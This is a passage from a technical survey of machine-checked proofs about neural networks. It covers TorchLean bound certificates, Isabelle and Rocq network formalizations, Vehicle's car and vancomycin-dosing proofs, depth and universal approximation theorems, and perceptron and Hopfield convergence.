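which is never below 1 on this range, and the answer is safe. The upper bound depends on α. With α = 0 it is x + 2, which can reach 3, while α = 1 gives 2, the true maximum. Algorithms of this kind belong to a family called CROWN, and the variant α-CROWN searches for good values of α.

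TorchLean implements both interval and affine bounds on the shared graph. It proves that, on a supported graph, if the evaluator returns a value for a node and the bounding procedure returns an interval for that node, the value lies in the interval. It also proves affine bounds correct for some operations, and uses the interval where it has no tighter rule.

### Checking a solver's answer

In a large network, finding good values of α is a hard optimization problem that specialized solvers handle much better than Lean. TorchLean can use their results without assuming they are correct. The solver writes a certificate, a file containing its proposed bounds for every node and the α values used to compute them. A checker written in Lean goes through the graph in order and recomputes each node's bounds from those of its inputs.

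In the two-neuron network, a certificate with the bound h₂ ≤ 0.8 would fail, because the interval checker computes an upper bound of 1. The checker would accept h₂ ≤ 1.5, which is loose but true. If the checker is sound, a bug in the solver can prevent a proof but cannot make the checker accept a false claim. Solvers may also divide the input range into pieces and bound each separately, in which case the checker must confirm that the pieces cover the whole range.

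Acceptance by the checker is not itself a Lean theorem. According to *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the TorchLean README, a guarantee about the network also requires a proof that the checker is sound and that its hypotheses hold. For a full Lean proof, the kernel must also check the evidence of acceptance.

### The experiments

The first experiment in *TorchLean* used 30 problems in the format of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. Each problem pairs a small MNIST network with a property to prove.

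| Method | Where it ran | Problems verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Affine bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Affine bounds with imported α values | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | external, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | external, graphics processor | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

A property may be true even if a method fails to verify it, as the interval bounds for the two-neuron network show. The imported α values made Lean faster but did not verify any more problems. The authors think that further progress would require better bounds inside the network or dividing the input range. The 13 results come from the solver and become TorchLean claims only after the Lean checker replays the certificates.

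In a second experiment, a classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. The checker certified 318 of the 360 as robust when each of the 64 input values may change by up to 0.02, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. This is an easy case because the classifier is linear and has no ReLU to approximate. The experiment tests whether the steps from model to certificate work together, but provides little evidence of how the method would perform on deep networks.

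The third concerned a neural network that controls a physical system. The aim was to show that a second function, called a Lyapunov function, falls as the system moves, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum. One stage of the method searches for points that violate this condition and adjusts the networks. With the same settings and starting weights, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. The results also did not match exactly, since the loss was positive at 9 of 10 candidate points in Python and at 7 in TorchLean. At this speed, bit-level arithmetic is useful for examining small computations closely but impractical for training large networks.

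### What lies outside the proof

The paper describes the Lean rows in the table as verified, but these six results come from running a program and are not theorems that Lean's kernel has checked. The program uses Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel cannot verify. If rounding pushed a slightly negative bound above zero, the program could report a false property as safe. Such rounding errors are tiny, and the results are probably right.

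A Python script also converts each ONNX file and its property into a form that Lean can read. If the script converted an operation incorrectly, Lean would check the wrong network. TorchLean was meant to solve this export problem, but it does so only for networks that users write in TorchLean from the start.

Code for graphics processors is also outside the proof. TorchLean can call routines written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but Lean's kernel does not check them. *TorchLean* includes a theorem that FlashAttention, a fast way to compute the attention step in language models, equals ordinary attention. In the paper's simplified listing, however, the Lean version of FlashAttention is defined as ordinary attention, so the equation holds trivially. *TorchLean* states that the theorem does not show that any particular CUDA program computes attention correctly.

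Their defence is that these boundaries are explicit. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* presents CUDA as another way to run the network that doesn't change the graph's formal meaning. According to TorchLean's *Why Verification Matters*, a typical claim combines a checked result with named assumptions about everything outside Lean. This is better than relying on the same assumptions without listing them, as verification tools usually do. An engineer can read the list and test each assumption on the machine being used.

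Even when it is stated explicitly, the assumption that a processor matches IEEE32Exec can be false. Some processors replace very small numbers with zero, or combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once, so they may not match. A theorem that assumes a match provides no guarantee for a machine that doesn't. TorchLean leaves the link between its arithmetic and real hardware to future work, so for now its strongest guarantees are about the graph.

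### Releases since May 2026 and related projects

TorchLean has changed quickly since the revised paper. Lean's package registry, Reservoir (2026), lists version 1.0 on 11 May, version 1.3 on 14 July and a further release on 4 August. The version described in the README goes beyond the paper in several ways. For example, on graphics processors it now uses LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, to compute tensor values and local gradients. Lean code still determines the order of the backward pass, but the proofs don't cover LibTorch, so part of the computation must still be trusted without proof.

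TorchLean also has more derivative proofs than before. For operators with a fixed number of inputs, it has a proof of the gradient with respect to each input, 166 in total. These proofs are over the real numbers, under conditions such as a nonzero divisor, and an automatic check fails if one is missing. For ReLU at 0, a separate certificate records which value the program returns. A new tactic checks backward rules that users write by hand, and the README's example is again softplus. If a rule is wrong, Lean displays the equations that the tactic could not prove.

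Users can now also mark a PyTorch model for checking with one line of Python. TorchLean then captures the model's graph and checks its structure and types, but PyTorch still runs the model. According to the README, these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

Other Lean projects partly overlap with TorchLean. SciLean is a library for scientific computing with arrays and automatic differentiation. *TorchLean* distinguishes itself from SciLean by its shape-typed graphs, general theorem about backpropagation and certificate checking. TensorLib aims to be a verified tensor library and was still under active development in May 2026. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, the companion code to a forthcoming book, is closer to TorchLean in its treatment of gradients. It derives the backward pass in Lean, with a machine-checked proof over the real numbers that this pass is the transposed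 Jacobian of the forward pass. It then sends the whole training step to an external compiler, which users have to trust.

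## Trained networks inside Isabelle and Rocq

A trained network is usually stored as a file of numbers, and a proof assistant cannot reason about a file. Projects in Isabelle and Rocq have handled small networks by writing the weights into a definition, which makes the network an ordinary function in the logic. The Vehicle framework instead gives the network only a name inside the proof assistant, has a separate solver examine the file, and assumes the solver's result. The choice of method determines how large the network can be and what a reader has to trust.

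### A network of 46 numbers in Isabelle

Certification standards such as BS EN 50128, for railway software, require a formal specification at their highest level. Existing tools for meeting these standards expect human-readable source code, which a trained network doesn't have. Brucker and Stell (2023) addressed this in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* with a prototype that imports networks trained in TensorFlow, and demonstrated it on a network that recognizes digits on a dot-matrix display. They published a formal development, *Formalizing Neural Networks*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs in November 2025.

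The development represents feed-forward networks in two ways. The first is a directed graph with neurons as vertices and weights on the edges. The second is a sequence of layers, as in TensorFlow, where all neurons in a layer share one activation function (the fixed nonlinear function applied after the weighted sum). The layer model has two variants. One uses lists, which Isabelle can execute easily, and Brucker and Stell recommend it for proving facts about a particular network. The other uses vectors and matrices, which suit general theorems about the model.

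They prove that the two layer variants are equivalent and that graphs can express everything layers can. A graph with an edge that skips a layer, however, has no direct counterpart in a plain sequence of layers. For networks that fit both models, the graph and the layers compute the same outputs, so a user can prove something in the more convenient model and transfer it to the other. The equivalence proof also checks the definitions, since a mistake in one would probably have blocked it.

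A new Isabelle command generates a definition of a network from the files saved by TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. It reads a text file that describes the layers and a binary file that holds the weights. The main example, Compass, has 9 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 4 outputs, with 46 weights and biases in total. Both layers are linear. The development verifies safety and correctness properties of its examples. Its library of desirable properties includes some about which output is largest and some about distances between inputs.

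The imported weights are enough to work out an example of such a property. If all nine inputs are 0, the outputs are about 0.49, −0.20, −0.10 and −0.38, so the network chooses the first class. Since the network is linear, the gap between the first two outputs is 0.689 plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and the absolute values of those weights add up to 19.85. If each input varies between −0.03 and 0.03, the gap can shrink by at most 0.03 · 19.85 ≈ 0.596, so it stays positive. The other two outputs remain further behind, so the network chooses the first class for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region. With a range of ±0.04 the claim would be false, because the gap could shrink by 0.794.

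To prove properties of a concrete network, Isabelle first unfolds the network's layers using stored equations. It can then prove the remaining numerical inequalities with interval arithmetic, trying four increasing levels of precision.

The import is ordinary code, so a bug in it could lead to theorems about the wrong network, a risk it shares with TorchLean's ONNX script. Even a correct import changes the numbers slightly. One constant in the Compass definition is 47920802/100000000, which can only be close to the stored value because a floating-point number is always a whole number times a power of two. The theorems are also about exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Neither difference matters much for a property with a gap of 0.09, but a claim that holds by a very small margin could fail in the deployed network.

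The development defines more than two dozen activation functions and gives derivatives for some of them, such as softplus, but not for ReLU. For functions that use eˣ, it also defines versions that replace eˣ with a Taylor polynomial such as 1 + x + x²/2. These are simpler to reason about, but they can behave very differently. For example, softmax turns the scores −3 and 0 into shares of 5 and 95 percent. With the short polynomial, the first score gets 71 percent, so the network would choose the other class. A longer polynomial reduces the error, but readers still have to check which version a theorem uses.

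### One ReLU neuron as two linear cases

Compass is easy to reason about because it is linear. Most networks are not, but a network built from linear layers and ReLU is piecewise affine. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) formalizes this property in Rocq so that proofs can use it. The paper defines a piecewise affine function as a finite list of pieces, each of which pairs an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) with a polyhedron (a region described by finitely many linear inequalities).

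ReLU has two pieces, 0 where z ≤ 0 and z where z ≥ 0. Both pieces include z = 0, so the definition requires a proof that they agree there, which they do. The overlap is deliberate, because solvers for linear problems usually work with ≤ rather than <. The overlap also rules out functions that jump, such as one that is 0 below zero and 1 above it. The definition excludes smooth curves such as tanh as well.

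For the neuron h₁ = max(0, x + 2) from the TorchLean example, a proof that h₁ ≥ 1 whenever x ≥ −1 has one case for each region. Substituting x + 2 for z turns the regions into x ≤ −2 and x ≥ −2. The first contradicts x ≥ −1, so nothing remains to prove there. In the second, h₁ is x + 2, which is at least 1 because x ≥ −1. Each case involves only linear inequalities, so Rocq's lra tactic can prove it automatically.

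The full example was y = h₁ − h₂ with h₂ = max(0, x). Each neuron is either off (returning 0) or on, which gives four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ −2 | 0 |
| on | off | −2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | x + 2 |
| on | on | x ≥ 0 | 2 |
| off | on | none | – |

For x between −1 and 1, only the two middle rows apply, and together they give the exact range of y, from 1 to 2.

The drawback is that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Aleksandrov and Völlinger build a ReLU layer by pairing every piece of one neuron with every piece of the next, and they combine layers in the same way. Each additional neuron therefore doubles the list, so 10 neurons give 1,024 pieces and 192 neurons give about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Many of these pieces are empty, like the last row of the table. For example, ten neurons that read a single input and bend at ten different points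 divide the line into only 11 intervals, but the construction also keeps the other 1,013 pieces. A practical method would have to avoid generating most of the empty pieces, and Aleksandrov and Völlinger name a local search through neighbouring pieces as their main candidate for future work.

### What the Rocq theorem leaves open

Aleksandrov and Völlinger's main result is a verified translation from a network to a single piecewise affine function. They prove that the two give the same output for every input in at least one of the function's pieces. The theorem would hold even if the function had no pieces, and they note that a further proof is needed to show that the pieces cover every input the network accepts. This proof seems within reach for linear and ReLU layers, because their theorem about combining two functions already guarantees that no covered input is lost.

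The example network in the paper has two inputs and one layer of two ReLU neurons. Aleksandrov and Völlinger do not prove any property of a trained network, and they leave the step of passing the pieces to lra for future work. They do prove that a property proved for the pieces also holds for the network on the inputs the pieces cover.

To import trained networks, they were working with a converter from the ONNX exchange format to their Rocq model. Gummersbach developed the converter in a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Berlin. It is written mostly in Rocq, and its core has been proved correct. This is stronger than the Isabelle import, where users must establish for each network that the import was correct. Users must still trust the formal definition of an ONNX file's meaning that such a proof needs, because only a person can compare that definition with the ONNX documentation.

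### Vehicle and the car that stays on the road

Often the property that matters also depends on the system around the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) takes up a problem from 1990 in which a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The goal is to prove that the car, steered by a neural network, never leaves the road, however long it drives.

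Vehicle splits this into two statements. Write N for the network, ψ for a property of the network alone, and Φ for the safety of the whole system:

ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(f)

The solver Marabou proves the first, and a person proves the second in a proof assistant. Since the second covers every function f, its proof doesn't involve the network's weights. The user writes ψ once in Vehicle's small language, and Vehicle translates it into a query for Marabou and into code for Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra. Agda is a proof assistant related to Rocq, and Imandra is an industrial prover used in finance.

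For the car, ψ is a bound on the output. If the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25

In other words, the network's output must stay within 1.25 of the simple rule r − 2s. At each step, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind, and the network's output is then added to the velocity. Most terms in these equations cancel, so the next position is the sum of the latest change in the wind, the network's deviation from the rule, and sensor errors of at most 3 · 0.25. The car is therefore less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 3 units from the middle of the road. Its next sensor reading is then below 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step, and by induction the result holds for any number of steps. Automatic tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited number of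 steps.

Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in all four systems. They do not report the size of the car's network or how long Marabou took.

### A dosing network and its limits

Their larger example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, for a total of about 9,100 weights and biases. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines establishes that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, after any number of doses and at any moment between them.

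Here ψ requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to be at most the limit. With the parameters in the exported file, the limit is 30 and a dose D adds at most about 0.0415 · D, so at a concentration of 20 the network may give a dose of up to about 240. The proof assumes that each dose peaks before the next is given. The effect of earlier doses is then already falling, so the concentration cannot exceed the sum that ψ bounds.

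The theorem holds for a standard simplified model that treats the body as a single volume of blood, and for patients within stated ranges, such as ages 18 to 89. It does not show that the treatment works, since a network that never gave any drug would also satisfy ψ.

Vehicle can also use ψ in training, by translating it into a loss that is small when the property nearly holds. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) formalizes six of the competing translations and reports errors in earlier published work. None of the six has all the desired properties. A poor translation can waste training time, but it does not invalidate the final theorem, because Marabou checks the finished network.

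### Trusting the solver and the translation

In the generated Rocq and Imandra files, the network is a function without a definition and ψ is an axiom. The Agda file instead calls Vehicle to check whether verification succeeded, and Vehicle compares the network file with a stored fingerprint to detect any change to the network. In Isabelle, ψ is an assumption of a locale, a named context whose theorems hold only under its stated assumptions. This seems the cleanest option, since no unproved statement about the network enters the rest of the development. In every case, the safety of the actual car depends on Marabou's result and Vehicle's translation of ψ, neither of which the proof assistant checks.

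The appendix to Daggitt and colleagues' paper appears to contain a faulty translation, although they consider such faults unlikely because their language is so small. The car's software rescales each sensor reading s before passing it to the network. The generated files for Agda, Isabelle and Imandra compute (s + 4)/8, but the Rocq file, as printed, lacks the brackets and under Rocq's usual rules computes s + 4/8. For s = 2, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second gives 2.5. The Rocq axiom is then about inputs that Marabou never checked. Rocq would not detect the error, because it has no information about the network that could contradict the axiom.

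The dosing case has a smaller mismatch. Daggitt and colleagues had to adapt the specification because Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, and for concentrations between 29.7 and 30 the exported axiom only requires a dose below 0.001. At exactly 30, such a dose could raise the concentration to about 30.00004. The excess is too small for a patient to notice, but it means the theorem's exact limit does not follow from that axiom.

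If the network were inside the logic, neither problem could arise in this form, because the proof assistant would compute with the actual weights. Daggitt and colleagues think this is impractical for realistic networks. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators and trained networks can have millions of weights, while earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra had trouble scaling and, by their count, supported only three operators. The network sizes so far support their view, since Compass has 46 numbers and the dosing network has about 9,100, which is still tiny by current standards. Daggitt and colleagues also know of no practical case in which someone needs to reason about a network's inner structure.

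A system could combine the two designs by having the solver produce evidence for its answer and a proof assistant check that evidence, as TorchLean's checker does with bounds. Marabou can already export proofs, and Imandra has a verified checker for them, but Vehicle does not yet use either. In the Isabelle version, a user who defines the network and imports such a proof of ψ can discharge the locale's assumption, and every theorem proved under that assumption then holds for that network.

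## Formal theorems about what networks can represent

The Isabelle import and Vehicle both start from a network with fixed weights. Other formal proofs cover every network of a given shape and establish which functions such a network could compute with some choice of weights. Depth theorems show that a small deep network can compute functions that a shallow network would have to be enormous to compute. Universal approximation theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it has enough neurons.

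### Circuits that multiply

In 2016, Cohen, Sharir and Shashua proved a depth theorem for convolutional arithmetic circuits, networks that multiply values where ordinary networks apply a function such as ReLU. *A Formal Proof of the Expressiveness of Deep Learning* (Bentkamp, Blanchette and Klakow, 2017) formalized the theorem's main case in Isabelle/HOL.

Such a circuit takes N vectors of M numbers each, where N is a power of 2, and first multiplies each vector by a weight matrix. A deep circuit then multiplies the results in pairs, entry by entry, and applies a weight matrix to each product. It repeats this until one vector remains. A shallow circuit multiplies all N results together in one step and applies a single final matrix.

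With two inputs the deep and the shallow circuit are the same, so the smallest interesting case has four, say a, b, c and d, with two numbers each. If the first matrices leave the inputs unchanged and the later ones simply add up entries, the deep circuit computes

y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) · (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂)

A shallow circuit of width Z computes a sum of Z terms. Each term is a product of four factors, and each factor is a weighted sum of the entries of one input. Multiplying out y gives four such terms, beginning with a₁b₁c₁d₁, so width 4 is enough. Width 3 is too small, but this is less obvious because a sum can sometimes be rewritten with fewer terms. For example, a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂ has four terms but equals the single product (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂).

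### The rank argument

Sixteen coefficients determine y, one for each way of picking an entry from each input. They form a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 tensor. The proof rearranges this tensor into a matrix, with the choices from a and c as rows and the choices from b and d as columns:

| | b₁d₁ | b₁d₂ | b₂d₁ | b₂d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁c₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁c₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂c₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
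| a₂c₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent rows, which is 4 here. In the matrix for a single term of the shallow circuit, each entry is a number that depends only on the row times a number that depends only on the column. All rows are then multiples of one row, so the rank is at most 1. A sum of Z such matrices has rank at most Z, so the shallow circuit needs width at least 4. If a and b were the rows instead, the matrix of y would have rank 1, and the same argument would give a lower bound of only 1 on the width.

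In general, the shallow circuit needs width at least r^(N/2), where r is the smaller of M and the width of the deep circuit's first layer. With r = 2 and N = 64 inputs, the bound is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, while a deep circuit of width 2 with one output has only 506 weights.

This bound can fail for special weights. Give one term of the small example an adjustable weight t:

(a₁b₁ + t·a₂b₂) · (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂)

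The diagonal of the matrix becomes 1, 1, t, t, and its determinant is t². If t = 0, width 2 is enough, but for every other t the shallow circuit still needs width 4. For larger circuits, the proof takes a square part of the matrix, and the determinant of this part is a polynomial in the deep circuit's weights. One choice of weights makes this part an identity matrix, which has determinant 1, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere. The points where such a polynomial vanishes have measure zero, meaning they fill no volume in the space of weights. The theorem in Isabelle is therefore that, for almost every choice of the deep circuit's weights, no shallow circuit of width below r^(N/2) computes the same function.

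Training could still reach the exceptions to "almost every", because it does not pick weights at random, and a method that pushes small weights to zero could end up at t = 0. The theorem also concerns only exact equality. If t is a millionth, a shallow circuit of width 2 does not equal the deep one but is very close to it for inputs of ordinary size.

Computers can store only finitely many values of the weights, and Bentkamp and colleagues estimated an upper bound on how many of these lie close to the exceptional set. For a circuit of realistic size, the bound is informative only if the computer can distinguish numbers that differ by 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far beyond the precision of ordinary machines. They conclude that shallow circuits may be more expressive in practice than the theorem suggests, although the true number of values close to the exceptional set could be smaller than the bound.

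### What the formal proof changed

The original proof is one long induction over the deep circuit that handles tensors, matrices, polynomials and measure theory in every step. Before formalizing the proof in Isabelle, Bentkamp and colleagues separated these parts so that measure theory appears only at the end. This also made the theorem stronger. The original proof showed that the exceptional weights have measure zero, and the new one shows that they are all zeros of a single nonzero polynomial. Cohen and colleagues later found the same improvement independently.

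The development has about 7,000 lines and uses only the standard axioms of higher-order logic. About 2,000 of those lines correspond to the eight pages of the original proof, and the rest are library code. Bentkamp and colleagues built a library for tensors, added rank to an existing matrix library, and proved the lemma about the zeros of polynomials.

Isabelle's measure theory library encoded the number of dimensions of a space in its type, but a type in Isabelle/HOL cannot depend on a variable such as N. (Lean allows this, and TorchLean uses it to put shapes into types.) Bentkamp and colleagues therefore defined a version of the measure that takes the number of dimensions as an ordinary argument. The library also had only the Borel measure, which applies to fewer sets than the Lebesgue measure, the usual formal notion of volume. They avoided having to define the Lebesgue measure by stating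 the theorem with "almost everywhere".

The final theorem does not mention tensors, so to understand it a reader has to check the definitions of the circuits and the measure but not the tensor library.

The formal proof compares only the deepest circuit with the shallowest, whereas Cohen and colleagues also compared circuits of any two depths. A bigger limitation is that few people use these circuits. For convolutional networks with ReLU, Cohen and Shashua found that the exceptional weights have positive measure, so the theorem does not hold for them in this form.

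### A depth theorem for ReLU networks

Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, proved a depth theorem for ReLU networks and checked it in Lean 4. It covers approximation as well as exact equality, but it is about one specially chosen function of d inputs:

F(x) = sin(4π√d · ‖x‖²)

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the error is the root-mean-square difference between the network and F. With two hidden layers, a network can reach any error ε between 0 and 1 with a width of at most a constant times d^(5/2) · (d + log(1/ε))/ε. The first layer approximates ‖x‖² and the second approximates the sine. If the network has only one hidden layer, the same limit on the size of its weights and a small enough error, its width must be at least a constant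 times 2^(d/4)/(d + log(1/ε))². This bound holds for every even d above some threshold.

The lower bound uses the symmetry of F, which has the same value at every point at a given distance from the origin. A neuron's contribution to F therefore depends only on the neuron's average over all rotations. A neuron in a single hidden layer varies in only one direction, and averaging cancels all but a share of at most 2^(−d/4) of its rapid oscillations. F consists largely of rapid oscillations, so building it with limited weights takes exponentially many neurons. The theorem guarantees that suitable constants exist but does not give their values, so it does not determine how many neurons are too few for d = 100, for example.

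The language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol helped write the Lean proofs. Bortolotto and colleagues themselves audited the Lean statements of their theorems, and an automatic check confirms that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Approximation with steep sigmoids

The sigmoid function, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem* (May 2025), Bryant, Woodcock and Foster prove in Isabelle that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids can approximate any continuous function on an interval. They describe their proof as the first complete formal proof of this theorem in a higher-order proof assistant. It follows a pen-and-paper proof by Costarelli and Spigler.

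The theorem, as their paper *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) presents it, has two assumptions. The function σ is bounded and tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. The function f is continuous on the interval [a, b], where a < b and both endpoints belong to the interval. Then for every ε > 0 there are a positive whole number N and a number w > 0 such that, for every x in [a, b],

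| f(a)·σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σₖ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁))·σ(w(x − xₖ)) − f(x) | < ε

The sum runs from k = 2 to k = N + 1, and xₖ = a + (k − 1)(b − a)/N. The expression before "− f(x)" is a network with one input and N + 1 hidden neurons.

When w is large, σ(w(x − xₖ)) is almost a step, close to 0 to the left of xₖ and close to 1 to the right. The network adds up such steps to make a staircase that follows f. For f(x) = x² on [0, 1] with N = 4, the steps are at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with heights 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.4375. At x = 0.6, the first two steps add up to 0.25, while f(0.6) is 0.36. The worst error of the ideal staircase is about the height of its tallest step, 0.4375, and falls to about 0.02 with N = 100. The extra term with f(a) supplies the starting height. Its step is at x₀, slightly to the left of the interval, so it is already close to 1 at a.

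The restriction to a closed, bounded interval is necessary. A finite sum of bounded functions is bounded, so no such network can stay close to x² on the whole real line, or to 1/x for all x between 0 and 1.

The formal proof has about 1,350 lines, two-thirds of which bound two errors. The first is the error from using sigmoids in place of perfect steps, which shrinks as w grows, and the second is the error from approximating f by a staircase, which shrinks as N grows. Isabelle's library defines limits through filters, an abstract notion that covers many kinds of limit at once. Bryant and colleagues had to add lemmas that translate these limits into the textbook definition, in which f(x) stays within ε of its limit for all x beyond some number. They also include a formula for every higher derivative of the sigmoid, although the approximation theorem does not need it.

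Bryant and colleagues object to the common remark that such theorems give no idea how many neurons are needed, because their proof contains a recipe. They apply it to

f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x)

on [0, 1] with ε = 0.01, and get N = 6,925 and a steepness w of about 61,237. This calculation is on paper, however, while the Isabelle theorem asserts only that some N and w exist.

### ReLU versions in Lean

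TorchLean includes a theorem that gives a sufficient number of neurons. It requires f to be Lipschitz, which means that, for some constant L, f never changes by more than L times the change in x. The network joins points on the graph of f with straight lines. According to LeanDojo's *Universal approximation (1D, explicit rate)*, part of TorchLean's documentation, ⌈2L(b − a)/ε⌉ + 1 hidden ReLU neurons are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the function above, L is about 6.855, which gives 1,372 neurons. The formula has to cover the worst function with a given L, so it can give far more neurons than a smooth function needs. For x² on [0, 1] with ε = 0.01, it gives 401, although six straight pieces would be enough.

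TorchLean first proves that polynomials can approximate any continuous function of several inputs on a compact (closed and bounded) set. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* notes that this step does not yet concern any particular kind of network. A further theorem shows that ReLU networks can approximate powers of a single number, and products can be written in terms of powers, for example xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. *TorchLean* reports a finished theorem for ReLU networks on compact sets, including boxes where every input lies between −1 and 1. These results are over the real numbers, but LeanDojo's *Exact ReLU interpolation and FP32 error lifting* describes how to turn them into theorems about 32-bit arithmetic using explicit bounds on rounding errors.

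In 1993, Leshno and colleagues proved on paper the more general theorem that every continuous activation function works unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because they limit the degree of what the network can produce. For example, a hidden layer that squares its inputs can only produce polynomials of degree at most 2, however wide it is. Leorasz's Lean project *uat_proof* aims to formalize this theorem but has completed only the first step. *Ridge Function Approximation Theorem Formalization* (Leorasz, 2025) offered a related result to Mathlib, and people replied that the code did not specify which versions of Lean and Mathlib it needed.

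### From possible weights to trained weights

The depth theorems limit what training can produce. In the four-input example, no weights make a shallow circuit of width 3 compute y, so no training method can produce one that does, whatever data it uses.

Universal approximation theorems imply only that suitable weights exist. LeanDojo's *Approximation Theory* contrasts these theorems, in which the network may depend on the target function and the permitted error, with certificates, which bound the outputs of one given network. The theorems don't establish whether training finds suitable weights. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, even fitting a single ReLU neuron with squared loss is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always succeeds. Bryant and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by setting the output weights without training, directly from the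 values of f at N + 1 points, which requires already knowing f.

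## Formal proofs about training

Training uses examples to adjust a network's weights in many small steps. Researchers have proved formal theorems about where those steps lead for a single neuron, for two older kinds of network and for losses with a favourable shape. Other formal proofs show that the loss itself correctly expresses a stated requirement.

### A limit on the perceptron's mistakes

Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957. It is a single neuron with a list of weights w, and it sorts an input x into class 1 or class −1 by the sign of the weighted sum w · x. Training starts with all weights at 0 and goes through the examples repeatedly. If an example has label y and y(w · x) is 0 or less, this counts as a mistake, and the weights change to

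w + yx

Otherwise they stay the same. A sum of exactly 0 has to count as a mistake, because weights of 0 would otherwise never change.

Suppose the examples are (2, 1) with label 1 and (1, 2) with label −1. The model misclassifies the first example, so the weights become (2, 1). The second example then has the sum 4, which has the wrong sign, so the weights become (1, −1). The sums are now 1 and −1, which both have the correct sign, so training stops after two mistakes.

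Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, programmed this algorithm in Rocq and proved that it always ends with a correct classifier if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Their proof limits the number of mistakes. The usual textbook limit is (R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest input and γ is the margin, meaning that some list of weights u, of length 1, satisfies y(u · x) ≥ γ for every input x with label y.

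The textbook proof compares two inequalities about the weights after k mistakes.

- Each mistake adds y(u · x) to u · w, and this is at least γ. Therefore u · w ≥ kγ.
- Each mistake changes the squared length of w from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2y(w · x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is never positive, because the weights change only after a mistake. Therefore ‖w‖² ≤ kR².

Since u has length 1, u · w cannot exceed ‖w‖. This gives kγ ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ (R/γ)².

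With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, no matter how many examples there are or how many numbers each input contains. In the small example above, R² = 5 and γ² = ½, so the limit is 10 mistakes, and the perceptron made 2.

If the data are not separable, training never stops. This happens, for example, when (0, 0) and (1, 1) have one label and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the other. Murphy and colleagues adapted their proof to the averaged perceptron, which returns the average of the weights during training instead of the final weights, but this is also a single-layer classifier.

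### An energy that never rises

A Hopfield network serves as a memory that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. It has loops, so its neurons can keep influencing each other. In *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) proved in Lean that the network eventually reaches a stable state. Their development has about 16,000 lines, and they believe it is the first formalization of Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines in any proof assistant.

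Each neuron u has an activation aᵤ of 1 or −1. The weight between two neurons is the same in both directions, and no neuron is connected to itself. To update neuron u, the network adds up the other activations, each multiplied by its weight. The neuron becomes 1 if this sum is at least its threshold θᵤ, and −1 otherwise. The proof uses an energy

E = −Σ wᵤᵥaᵤaᵥ + Σ θᵤaᵤ

where the first sum counts each pair of neurons once. When neuron u changes, the energy changes by

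(old aᵤ − new aᵤ) · (weighted sum − θᵤ)

If the neuron changes from −1 to 1, the first factor is −2 and the second is at least 0, so the energy falls or stays the same. If it changes from 1 to −1, the first factor is 2 and the second is negative, so the energy falls.

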